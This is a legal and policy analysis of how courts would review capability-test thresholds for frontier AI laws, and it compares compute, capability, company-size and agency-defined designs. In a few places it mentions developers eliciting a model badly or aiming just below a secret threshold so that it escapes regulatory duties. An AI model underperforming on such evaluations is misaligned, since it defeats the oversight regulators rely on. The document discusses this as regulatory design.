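American courts can refuse to enforce a rule against someone who had no fair way of knowing what it required. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the broadcasting regulator had penalized television networks for brief indecency, including about seven seconds of nudity on ABC. The Supreme Court set aside the regulator's decisions, including fines of about $1.24 million against ABC and its stations, because the policy at the time of the broadcasts did not make clear that such brief material was a violation. The Court said rules must be clear so that people know what to do and officials cannot enforce the law arbitrarily.

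A binding law with a secret threshold would be vulnerable on two grounds. A company could not work out whether the law applied to its model, and outsiders could not tell whether officials had treated two rivals alike.

*Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) is more helpful to a regulator. An Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and one shop argued that the phrase was too vague. The Supreme Court upheld the rule. The Court allows more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses can plan ahead and ask officials what a rule means. It also allows more when the penalties are civil instead of criminal.

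A law that let developers ask whether a model was covered, as the order does, would therefore have a reasonable defence if they got the answer before any duty began. But a developer can get a firm answer only once it has a model to test, and by then it may have spent a great deal on training. Publishing the threshold and the kinds of task in the test would let developers plan earlier.

In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), an appeals court upheld an unpublished federal directive on checking airline passengers' identification. The court read the directive in private and ruled against the traveller who had challenged it, partly because airline staff had told him what he had to do. An official could explain that rule without showing anyone the text, but explaining a capability threshold would mean revealing the required score and what the test measures.

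Under the Freedom of Information Act, if an agency fails to publish a rule in the Federal Register as required, it cannot use the rule against anyone who had no actual and timely notice of its terms. A private briefing could therefore bind the companies that attended but not a startup that wasn't invited. However, this protection might not extend to the NSA's test, because the Act exempts properly classified material.

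### Answering secret evidence

A company that knows the rule may still need to dispute a finding made under it. In the leading case, *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a company with Chinese owners had bought four wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) restricted the projects on security grounds, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. A federal appeals court held that the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but did not have to show it classified evidence.

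An AI developer could make the same argument if the government blocked the release of its model, but it would have to persuade the court that the order took away property. A duty to file a notice would be much less likely to count as taking away property. Even if the argument succeeded, the developer might gain little, because the score, questions and transcripts could all be classified. The unclassified evidence might be only a statement that the model had crossed the threshold.

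### The right to be heard in Europe

EU law protects companies more. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an EU body takes a decision against them, to receive reasons for it, and to see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality. The AI Act applies these rights to developers of general-purpose models. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. For other measures, a product-safety rule incorporated into the Act requires the Commission to state its exact grounds and normally to give the developer at least ten working days to respond.

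The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter than the American court about secret rules for air passengers. In 2005 security staff in Vienna removed Gottfried Heinrich from a plane because his hand luggage contained tennis racquets. The EU had never published the annex that listed the banned items. The court ruled in 2009 that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals. An unpublished capability threshold would probably fail for the same reason.

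A court is more likely to accept secret test questions. In 2013, in a case about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen, the court accepted that security may justify withholding evidence from the person concerned. But judges must be able to examine the evidence, and the authority may have to give that person a summary. If the authority withholds the evidence from the judges too, they decide the case only on what it has disclosed. The Commission could therefore keep its live test questions from a developer, but it would have to show them to the court if it wanted to rely on the score.

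### Why a voluntary scheme escapes most of this

Most of these protections apply when a government requires something or takes something away. Under Executive Order 14409, a company can decline to submit a model without breaking any rule or losing any legal right, so a court would have little to review, even if the test were secret.

Declining a voluntary review may still be risky. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy. The government had acted under separate powers and lifted the controls on 30 June, but any developer thinking of refusing a review would remember the episode. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and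 damage a company's reputation. A company that wanted a court to treat the scheme as compulsory would have to prove that it faced such pressure.

The NSA's threshold would determine people's legal duties if Congress required every covered frontier model to undergo review, or if a state attached fines to the same category. The government would then have to defend both the threshold's secrecy and its accuracy. The order is therefore evidence that companies will cooperate with a classified test, but not that a court would enforce one.

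### Public rules with secret questions

Driving examiners keep the test route secret but publish the skills they check and how they mark them. An AI regulator could publish the threshold, the kinds of task, the tools allowed, the token budget, the scoring rule and some sample tasks, and keep secret only the tasks used in the actual test.

The samples would give a developer quite precise notice. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the regulator publishes 100 sample tasks, and the live test has 200 tasks of the same kind. If a model scores 40% on the samples, the typical gap between that score and its live score is:

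√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/200)) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points

The threshold is 10 points away, so the model has only about a 5% chance of crossing it. A model that scores 47% on the samples has about a 31% chance, so its developer should prepare for the duty. With 400 sample tasks, a model that scores 43% would also have only about a 5% chance of crossing the threshold.

Publishing sample tasks works only if they are as hard as the live tasks and developers don't train on the samples. To compare their difficulty, the regulator could run several reference models on both sets and publish the average score for each. For dangerous subjects, the samples could use software flaws that companies have already fixed, or harmless organisms that need similar laboratory skills. NIST's image-analysis tests already grade models on exclusive data, according to Kelley (2026), *NIST unveils new AI evaluation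 platform*.

Publishing the threshold would make it easier for developers to aim just below it. But large developers could probably infer a secret threshold anyway, and the checks on underperformance described earlier don't depend on keeping it secret.

The regulator would also have to control where the test runs. If the regulator sends live tasks to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them all. Running the model on government computers avoids this, but the developer then has to trust the government not to leak or lose the model.

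### Letting someone else check the test

A developer's lawyers could examine secret tasks if they had security clearances. Lawyers for detainees at Guantánamo Bay have worked this way, reading classified evidence that they could not discuss with their clients. The developer would also need a cleared engineer to catch technical mistakes. One of UK AISI's hacking tasks, for example, named the wrong file, which only someone who understood the task would notice. Large developers that sell to the military may already employ people with clearances, but a startup probably doesn't, and getting clearances can take months. The law could let a startup choose from a list of cleared experts whom the government pays.

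The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on AI developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres would be well suited to check that the tasks work and that the NSA treats similar models alike. But their main customers include the agencies they would be checking, so they are less independent of the government than of the developers. The law should let them publish an unclassified opinion, including any disagreement with the NSA.

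### Retests and later disclosure

A right to retest would help a developer that cannot see the questions. The details matter, because a careless rule would let more dangerous models through. Take a threshold of 50% and a test of 200 tasks. The developer can ask for a second test with 200 new tasks whenever its model scores above the threshold:

| Rule | Model with a true rate of 47% wrongly covered | Model with a true rate of 53% missed |
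|---|---|---|
| No retest | 20% | 20% |
| Covered only if above the threshold both times | 4% | 36% |
| Covered if above the threshold on all 400 tasks combined | 8% | 24% |

Combining the results is the better rule because it removes more than half of the wrongful findings and only slightly increases the number of dangerous models missed. It would not correct a fault that both sets of tasks share, so a different team should write or at least check the second set.

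The regulator could also publish tasks after retiring them, so that outsiders can find mistakes the test's designers missed. In 1981 the College Board, which runs American university entrance exams, raised the scores of about 240,000 students after a teenager showed that its official answer to a geometry question was wrong. If disclosure reveals an error in an AI test, the regulator should recalculate past scores and lift any duty that depended on the mistake.

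Disclosing test tasks would be safer for hacking than for biology. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix, whereas instructions for making a virus stay dangerous. For biology, the regulator might never be able to publish more than an assessor's report and some harmless examples. It should therefore have other evidence, which the developer can see, before it uses a secret biology score to keep a model off the market.

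## How would a court review a capability threshold?

A company can challenge a capability threshold by arguing that the agency had no power to set it, that the threshold is unreasonable, or that the company's own model did not cross it. American judges apply a different standard to each argument, so an agency with excellent test results can still lose because Congress worded the statute carelessly.

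| Company's argument | What the judge asks | Deference to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| The agency lacked the power | What did Congress authorize? | None required |
| The threshold is unreasonable | Did the agency weigh the evidence and explain its choice? | Considerable, above all for scientific predictions |
| This model did not cross it | Does the evidence support the finding? | Considerable, if the testers followed the official procedure |

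### The power to set the threshold

From 1984 to 2024, a doctrine called Chevron deference gave agencies a large advantage in legal disputes about their power. A judge first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency in charge, even if the judge thought another was better.

The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They can still give weight to the agency's view, especially if it dates from around the time the statute was passed, has stayed consistent or rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but they don't have to follow it.

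*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over small electric motors. A federal energy law defines "small electric motor", but the definition doesn't settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy adopted a definition that covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything over 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court ruled for the department because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

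Today a judge would compare the two definitions and choose the one that fits the statute better. The department could argue that Congress implicitly gave it the power to define the term, because the law tells it to set efficiency standards and testing requirements for these motors. That argument would be less likely to succeed than the one that won in 2011, since the law never expressly tells the department to write a definition.

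Congress can still leave a definition to an agency. One of the majority's examples is a law on reporting nuclear facility defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When a statute delegates a decision like this, the judge checks only that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly.

Lawyers disagree about how much freedom this leaves agencies. Sohoni, in *Chevron's Legacy*, points out that Congress can delegate without using particular wording, and that agencies could keep much of the discretion they had. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, stress that the Supreme Court has since confirmed that judges decide for themselves what statutes mean. (Mulvey was a lead counsel in Loper Bright, and both work for an advocacy group, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation.)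 The two positions are partly compatible, because a judge can decide independently that Congress left a choice to the agency, and the agency then makes that choice.

Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that many of these questions are not really legal ones. She asked how a judge would know when an alpha amino acid polymer counts as a "protein", or how much aircraft noise is consistent with restoring the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon. She predicted that courts would play "a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. The majority replied that judges routinely handle technical statutes, with help from parties who know the subject.

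Her Grand Canyon example closely resembles the problem of a capability threshold. In both cases, somebody has to turn ordinary words into a number, and a judge can't find the permitted number of flights by reading the statute more carefully. But according to *Legal Considerations*, she somewhat overstated the effect on AI, because Congress can avoid the problem by delegating expressly.

### A law that covers "dangerous capabilities"

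Suppose Congress requires developers to notify the government of any model with "dangerous capabilities" but does not define the term. The agency in charge adopts a rule that covers any model scoring at least 50% on a set of 200 hacking tasks. A developer whose model scores 53% sues, arguing that a hacking ability is dangerous only if it works against a defended network.

The agency would probably have won under Chevron, since both readings are reasonable, but now the judge has to choose between them. The agency could show that models above 50% do much better in realistic attacks, which might well persuade the judge. But it couldn't derive a line at 50%, rather than 45% or 60%, from the words "dangerous capabilities". The judge could also prefer a reading of "dangerous" that no developer could apply before release, such as an ability to contribute materially to a serious attack.

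Congress could prevent most of this by covering models with "dangerous capabilities, as defined by regulations that the Secretary shall issue and update". The agency could then choose the threshold. The word "dangerous" would still limit that choice, so a court would probably reject a threshold based on school mathematics unless the agency could show that the scores predict danger.

The statute should also list the kinds of evidence the agency may use. *Legal Considerations* warns that an agency with the power to update a compute threshold might be allowed to consider only compute. A list that included benchmarks, human trials and simulated attacks would let the agency change its test without going back to Congress.

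### Limits on what Congress can delegate

Under the major questions doctrine, judges reject an agency's claim to power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly authorized it. *Legal Considerations* imagines a statute that requires licences for frontier models and tells an agency to define and update the "technical conditions" for them. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then someone invents a kind of AI that reaches leading capabilities with little compute, and the agency adds a capability threshold to cover it. A judge sceptical of regulation could decide that Congress never clearly approved this expansion, even though the statute's wording seems to allow it.

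Supreme Court justices disagree about when the major questions doctrine applies. In February 2026 the Court held, 6–3, that an emergency law allowing the President to "regulate" imports did not authorize tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. A duty to notify the government is much less likely to raise a major question than a licence requirement. An agency with licensing powers would be safest if the statute explicitly mentioned capability thresholds.

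Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency discretion only if it also provides an "intelligible principle" to guide it. This test is easy to pass. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

Challengers tried again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court case that the comment discusses. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes communications services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's projected costs by the companies' projected revenue to get the share of that revenue each must pay, which was 25.2% in early 2022. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit. The Court disagreed, 6–3. The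 majority found enough guidance in the statute, which requires contributions to be "sufficient" for the programme and specifies whom the programme serves and what kinds of service it can fund.

The statute describes the subsidized services as an "evolving level" that the FCC must redefine as technology advances, and the Court accepted this because the other criteria still limited the agency. Congress could therefore let an agency move a capability threshold as models improve, as long as the statute fixes the purpose and the criteria.

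A private company prepares the fund's projections, and the Court allowed this because the FCC can revise the figures and makes the final decision. An AI agency could use scores from private testers such as METR or Epoch AI on the same terms. A statute that made every future Epoch AI score binding automatically would be much harder to defend in court. Congress also could not let leading developers set the threshold for their rivals, since the Court struck down a similar arrangement among coal producers in 1936.

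Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but, according to SCOTUSblog, left open whether he would reach the same result for an independent agency that makes policy outside the President's control. A legislature that wanted to protect an AI regulator from political pressure would have to consider that he might rule differently.

### How judges have treated technical limits since 2024

The most useful recent case for a capability threshold is the D.C. Circuit's *Solar Energy Industries Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025). A 1978 law makes utilities buy electricity from small renewable power plants, defined as those with a "power production capacity" of no more than 80 megawatts. Broadview, a solar project in Montana, has panels that can generate 160 megawatts, a battery that can supply 50, and inverters that can convert only 80 at a time into the form the grid uses.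 Its capacity depends on what counts:

| What counts | Capacity, in megawatts | Small enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The panels alone | 160 | No |
| Power sent to the grid, plus power stored in the battery | 130 | No |
| Power sent to the grid | 80 | Yes |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) first chose 160, then switched to 80. The D.C. Circuit upheld this under Chevron in 2023. After Loper Bright, the Supreme Court told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, and two of the three judges concluded for themselves that 80 was right. They reasoned that the statute refers to the capacity of the whole "facility" and that the grid can use only converted power. FERC's 44 years of measuring plants this way also supported their conclusion. The dissenting judge thought the power that charges the battery should count too, which gave 130. LexBlog reports that nobody asked the Supreme Court to review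 the new decision.

An AI regulator would face the same kind of dispute. A model's "capability" could mean what it can do with safeguards off and the best available scaffold, or what customers can get from the finished product. A new agency would have no 44-year practice to cite, so the statute should specify which meaning applies.

A well-chosen unit can also rule out some arguments. In *Solar Energy Industries Association v. FERC* (2023), as summarized by Justia, the utilities objected that FERC had considered Broadview's output at one moment rather than over time. The court answered that the statute uses megawatts, which measure power at a moment, while megawatt-hours measure output over time. A capability statute that specified a 50% success rate on single attempts would similarly rule out arguments for using an 80% rate or the best of ten attempts.

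Broadview's case lasted five years from FERC's first order to the final ruling. If a case about a model took that long, the developer would probably have retired the model long before the ruling.

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) examines court decisions that cited the ruling in its first six months. In those decisions, lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84% of the time but upheld other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases, more than 60% of the time. Craig thinks many of the rules would have failed even without the ruling, and challengers pick the most vulnerable rules, so the 84% figure doesn't predict how a careful rule would fare. Still, the contrast suggests that an agency is more likely to lose in court over setting a threshold than over later applying it to a model.

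### Is the threshold reasonable?

*Chevron* concerned only the meaning of statutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that when Congress has given an agency a policy choice, judges still use a more forgiving standard, overturning the choice only if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The leading case is State Farm (1983). Federal officials had dropped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because most carmakers planned to install automatic belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the officials, who had never considered simply requiring airbags. Under that ruling, an agency has to examine the relevant data, deal with the important parts of the problem and explain how the facts led to its choice.

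Judges defer to agencies most on scientific predictions. In Baltimore Gas (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, for reactor licensing, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, though nobody could be sure of that. The Supreme Court accepted the assumption because the Commission had openly considered the uncertainty and was making predictions "at the frontiers of science".

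The Court repeated this principle in Seven County (2025), a case about the environmental review of a Utah railway, and confirmed that judges interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. An agency regulating AI could therefore expect a great deal of deference on whether a 50% score predicts successful attacks, but none on whether its statute covers hacking. Mulvey and Pepson think the Court may soon have a chance to clarify how strict State Farm review should be now that it has overruled Chevron.

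An agency does not have to prove that its number is the best possible one. In a 1982 telephone case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that drawing a line involves judgement, but held that an agency may not "pluck a number out of thin air". In 2009 the same court struck down an FCC rule that barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of subscribers, because the FCC had not properly accounted for competition from satellite television. In 1994 it rejected the EPA's decision to class a chemical as a high-risk pollutant, because the agency's general computer model did not fit how that chemical behaves.

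A capability threshold could fail for either reason. A hacking threshold based on trials of people using 2025 chatbots would not account for agents that now do all of the hacking themselves, much as the FCC failed to account for satellites. And a general benchmark might not fit a specialized model, such as one trained on protein sequences.

### The evidence behind the number

An agency also has to show the public the data it relied on. In Portland Cement (1973), the EPA had used tests at existing cement plants to set emission limits for new ones, but released the full details of the tests only after issuing the rule. The D.C. Circuit sent the rule back, holding that an agency may not rely on data that, to a critical degree, is "known only to the agency".

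The court went further in 2008. The FCC had published its staff's studies of radio interference with some passages blacked out, and the court ordered it to release the missing parts. Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, disagreed. He wrote that the Portland Cement rule had a "shaky legal foundation", because the statute on agency procedure doesn't mention a duty to disclose such material. The Supreme Court may eventually agree with him, but an agency that withheld material on that assumption would be risking its whole regulation.

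The disclosure duty is a problem for an agency that wants to keep its test questions secret, or that relies on results a developer has redacted. The agency could reasonably withhold the live questions if it published sample tasks, every model's scores and its method of analysis. For a 50% line on hacking tasks, it would need a public record with at least:

- scores for many models, including some just above and just below 50%, with margins of error
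- evidence that models above the line do clearly better in realistic attacks
- the results of drawing the line elsewhere, such as at 40% or 60%, and what the duty would cost companies in each case
- reasons for the chosen scaffold, token budget and number of attempts
- repeat tests by a second laboratory
- an explanation of why a compute threshold would not do the job
- answers to the main objections from developers and outside scientists

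An agency could probably gather most of this evidence for a hacking threshold by testing the same set of models on short tasks and simulated networks like those UK AISI uses. A biology threshold would be harder to defend, because the largest laboratory trial found no clear uplift and the models it tested are now old. A court might still uphold a cautious biology threshold under Baltimore Gas if the agency admitted the uncertainty and attached only a light duty to it.

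The supercomputer limit of 2006 would have been hard to defend under this standard, because auditors found no documented basis for it. But export controls are mostly exempt from this kind of review, so officials never had to justify the number to a judge.

### Did this model cross the line?

Drink-driving law shows how courts handle an individual measurement. American states make it an offence to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the body, usually 0.08%, whether or not the driver seems drunk. Because a legislature chose the number, judges do not ask whether 0.07% would have been better, so drivers challenge the measurement instead.

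How a statute describes the measurement can decide the case. A breath machine estimates blood alcohol from breath using a standard ratio, but the true ratio varies from person to person, and drivers in California used to argue that theirs was unusual. The legislature then defined the offence by breath alcohol as well as blood alcohol, and in 1994 the state's Supreme Court held that a driver's personal ratio was no longer relevant to that offence.

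An AI law could likewise attach the duty to a score of 50% on the official test rather than to an "ability to carry out cyberattacks". A company could then no longer argue that the score overstated what its model does in the real world. This would be fair only if the agency had already defended the link between score and danger when it adopted the test, and if companies could ask for an exemption when the test plainly did not fit their model.

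Courts also require proof that breath machines are reliable. In State v. Chun (2008), drivers in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, the machine the state's police used. Experts for both sides examined its source code and found a programming error that could produce a wrong result when the machine took a third breath sample. The state's Supreme Court accepted the machine as generally reliable, but ordered a correction for that error and more frequent calibration. In later cases, prosecutors had to show that the particular machine was in working order and that a qualified operator had followed the official procedure, but they did not have to prove again that the technology worked.

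This approach would work well for AI. A court could examine the test once, with neutral experts reading the secret questions and the grading code. Disputes about individual models would then be about whether the testers had used the right version of the model, the full token budget and working tools.

In 2018 the same court excluded the results of more than 20,000 breath tests because a police sergeant had skipped a temperature check when calibrating Alcotest machines. Nobody had to prove that any particular result was wrong. If an AI tester forgot to check transcripts for technical faults, a court could exclude those test results too, though on a smaller scale.

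A regulator would usually have a lighter burden of proof than a prosecutor, because most agency hearings only require showing that a fact is more likely than not. If a model scores 53% on 200 tasks and the agency knows nothing else about it, there is about an 80% chance that its true success rate is over 50%. That probability is high enough for a civil finding but far too low for a criminal conviction.

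Fines could slow the process. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties. A developer facing a large fine for ignoring a capability threshold could ask for a jury too. If it got one, the agency would have to explain token budgets and error margins to jurors with no technical background.

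### State courts

The AI laws now in force in the United States are state laws, and Loper Bright does not govern how state courts read them. Craig found that state courts mostly treat the ruling as irrelevant to their own administrative law. Hawaii's Supreme Court condemned the ruling, while courts in states that had never deferred to agencies, or had already stopped, tended to approve of it.

Courts in one state could therefore uphold a capability rule that courts in another would strike down. California's judges give an agency's reading of a statute as much weight as the circumstances justify, but they scrutinize a rule less when the legislature has delegated the power to make it. New York's judges tend to defer to the agency when a question calls for technical knowledge and to decide for themselves when it concerns only the statute's wording. A state legislature can avoid the problem by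 putting the number in the statute, as all three states did with 10^26 operations, but it would then have to amend the statute whenever the test changed.

### Review in the European Union

If the European Commission designates a model as having systemic risk, the developer has about two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. On complex technical questions, the judges look for a "manifest error of assessment". They check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion, but they do not redo the analysis. They review fines more closely, because the AI Act lets them cancel, reduce or increase them.

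This review can be demanding. The EU classified some powdered forms of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. In 2022 the General Court annulled the classification because the EU's scientific committee had left out relevant factors when calculating how much the particles had overloaded the lungs in a key study. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2025. A developer could challenge a benchmark score in the same way, for example by showing that the testers had ignored tasks nobody could solve.

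The Commission could lawfully designate a model before anyone had proved that it caused harm, as long as it had real test results to support the decision. In 2002 EU judges upheld a ban on adding an antibiotic to animal feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. They held that EU institutions may take precautions before the science is settled, and may depart from expert advice if they give scientific reasons of similar quality. But the institutions may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

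The closest precedent for the AI Act's presumption is in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if its value and user numbers pass set thresholds. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that its high market value came mainly from its business in China. In July 2024 the General Court rejected ByteDance's challenge, reasoning that a high worldwide value still showed the company's financial strength. A developer that tried to rebut the 10^25 FLOP presumption with a few mediocre benchmark results could expect a similar result.

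A court could also annul a decision because the Commission set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervision fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under another law, the Digital Services Act. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in its decisions on individual companies, but the law required a delegated act. A developer could make the same objection if the Commission applied a scoring formula like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed without first adopting it in a delegated act. The objection might fail, because Annex XIII already lets the Commission consider benchmarks when it designates a single model, but a delegated act would be safer.

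Suing does not normally suspend a company's duties. ByteDance asked for a suspension while its case was pending, and the court's president refused. The court expedited the case but still took eight months. Zalando, an online shop that challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act, waited more than two years for a judgment and lost.

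## How could capability tests and simpler measures be combined in one law?

A statute can use a cheap measure for one decision and a capability test for another. Governor Newsom asked for advice on regulating frontier models in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The team that replied, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compared four kinds of threshold:

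| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | When a developer knows the result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, such as its staff or revenue | Workplaces with ten or fewer employees keep fewer injury records | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models |
| The cost, such as training compute | Air pollution permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons a year | Before training, as an estimate | Predicts risk poorly |
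| The model, such as its test scores | Lead limit of 100 parts per million in children's products | After development | Nobody has settled which tests to trust |
| The impact, such as the number of users | EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Developers may not know, especially for open models |

By default, they advise lawmakers to choose the threshold that matches the law's purpose. For a law against the misuse of dangerous abilities, that is a threshold based on test results. But they also want lawmakers to consider how early a developer can know the result, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. They want officials to be able to replace the measure as well as change the threshold's value.

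### One model under six designs

Suppose a startup trains a model called Heron with 8 × 10^24 operations. Heron is mediocre at most things but good at hacking. Its true success rate on an official hacking test of 200 tasks is 55%, and the legal threshold is 50%. Over three years the startup has earned $30 million and spent $150 million on AI.

| Design | Does the law reach Heron? | Who has to prove what? |
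|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then tests | No | The developer counts operations; either side could bear the burden on capability |
| Tests that move the compute line | Not for almost three years | The regulator justifies each new line |
| Either measure alone | Yes, if somebody tests it | The regulator proves the score |
| Company size or spending | No | The company's accounts settle the matter |
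| A definition kept by an agency | Only if hacking ability is enough by itself | The agency justifies the definition and shows that the model meets it |
| Licensed auditors, as in the FRONTIER Act | No | The company persuades its auditor; the government justifies any suspension |

### Compute first, then tests

Heim and Koessler propose using compute to select which models to examine, and test results to determine which of those face heavier duties, such as delaying a release. Bommasani and colleagues also think compute works best as a first filter, if a law uses it at all. The Center for Data Innovation objects that compute thresholds can put models with identical abilities under different rules.

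Heron illustrates that objection. Its training compute was less than a tenth of the American threshold, so no official would test it. A legislature could lower the filter to 5 × 10^24 operations, but that would also cover every model above the EU's threshold, probably more than a hundred by the end of 2028.

For a model that does pass the filter, a wrong score does relatively little harm, because the basic duties apply anyway. The law still has to decide who must prove what the model can do. It could presume that a model above the compute line is dangerous, much as the EU presumes high-impact capabilities. But a developer that has to prove its model is weak gains by testing it badly, so the presumption works only if somebody else runs the test or checks the elicitation.

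### Tests that move the compute line

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system for halting very large training runs. They reject tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because such tests miss risks that nobody has thought of. Instead, they would use a broad set of capability tests to adjust the compute limit when models reach a given level of performance with less compute than before. They would also leave a large safety margin, because the tests are imprecise.

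If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, a line that starts at 10^26 would take this long to reach Heron:

9 × log₂(10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^24)) ≈ 33 months

Heron would probably be obsolete by then. A regulator could react faster by using hacking tests to set the compute threshold, because Heron shows that 8 × 10^24 operations are enough to train a model that is good at hacking. But the threshold would then fall more than tenfold for everyone and cover many larger models that are poor at hacking.

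A wrong score is serious here because it changes the threshold for the whole industry. If contamination made a small model look as capable as a large one, the regulator would lower the threshold too far, and dozens of companies could be given legal duties by mistake.

American legislators have resisted giving officials this power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the threshold could only rise, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, wants the law to allow decreases too. California's legislature removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53 by regulation, one of several concessions to opponents, according to a State Assembly committee analysis.

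### Either measure alone

King goes further, proposing that a model below the compute threshold still count as a frontier model if it does well enough on any one of several benchmarks. The Commerce Department would choose and update these benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises a similar possibility, with one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers.

Of the six designs, this is the only one that clearly covers Heron, but it depends on someone testing the model, and the startup has good reason not to. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York law on AI that let companies decide whether it applied to them. Many showed no visible sign of complying, and outsiders could not tell whether those companies were exempt or breaking the law.

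A legislature could instead require a short hacking test for every general-purpose model above a low compute floor, such as 10^24 FLOP. At UK AISI's average of about $10 a run, 200 tasks would cost about $2,000 per model. Testing 5,000 models would cost the whole industry about $10 million, plus staff time. This weakens the objection that capability triggers would overburden startups, at least for hacking, though there is no equally cheap test of real uplift in biology.

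Adding more tests also produces more false alarms. Suppose Commerce names five tests of 200 tasks each, with a line at 50%, and a harmless model has a true success rate of 45% on all of them. It has about an 8% chance of crossing the line on a given test by luck. If the errors are independent, its chance of crossing at least one line is:

1 − 0.92^5 ≈ 34%

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests correcting such mistakes by letting officials with technical knowledge grant exemptions quickly. Failing to cover a model that should be covered is harder to correct. Heron has an 8% chance of scoring below the line on its hacking test, and if it did, no other rule would cover it.

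### Company size or spending

A law could also regulate the company without scoring its models. The duties would then cover everything a large developer does, including its work on models that only its staff use. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes the best case for looking at whole companies, arguing that harm can come from weak security or bad decisions as well as from a model's abilities.

Bommasani and colleagues consider general measures of company size mostly unsuitable. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic looked small by number of employees in 2025. A size test can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The FRONTIER Act's test of AI spending avoids part of this problem. But the bill also requires high revenue, and King warns that this could exclude a research company that spends more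 than $10 billion before it sells anything. King would let either high AI spending or high revenue place a company in the top tier.

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches, and most of its duties depend on both the revenue and compute thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, legislators added a $100 million revenue test to protect startups. They later raised it to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

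Brookings reports a worry that such thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where a company's duties jump as soon as it crosses one. The cliff matters more for compute thresholds than for revenue thresholds, because few companies would give up revenue to avoid light duties.

A wrong score can't affect whether this system covers a company, but the system doesn't cover a dangerous model from a small company at all. If a very large developer bought the startup, a purely company-level law would then cover Heron. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would still not treat it as a frontier model, because both define that term by compute.

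### A definition kept by an agency

Under the Center for Data Innovation's proposal, CAISI would write and update the definition in consultation with the private sector. The wording would determine whether the definition covered Heron. A definition that required strong general ability as well as a dangerous skill would not cover it.

King wants Congress to fund CAISI generously as a source of shared test methods but leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. The sponsors' earlier discussion draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI.

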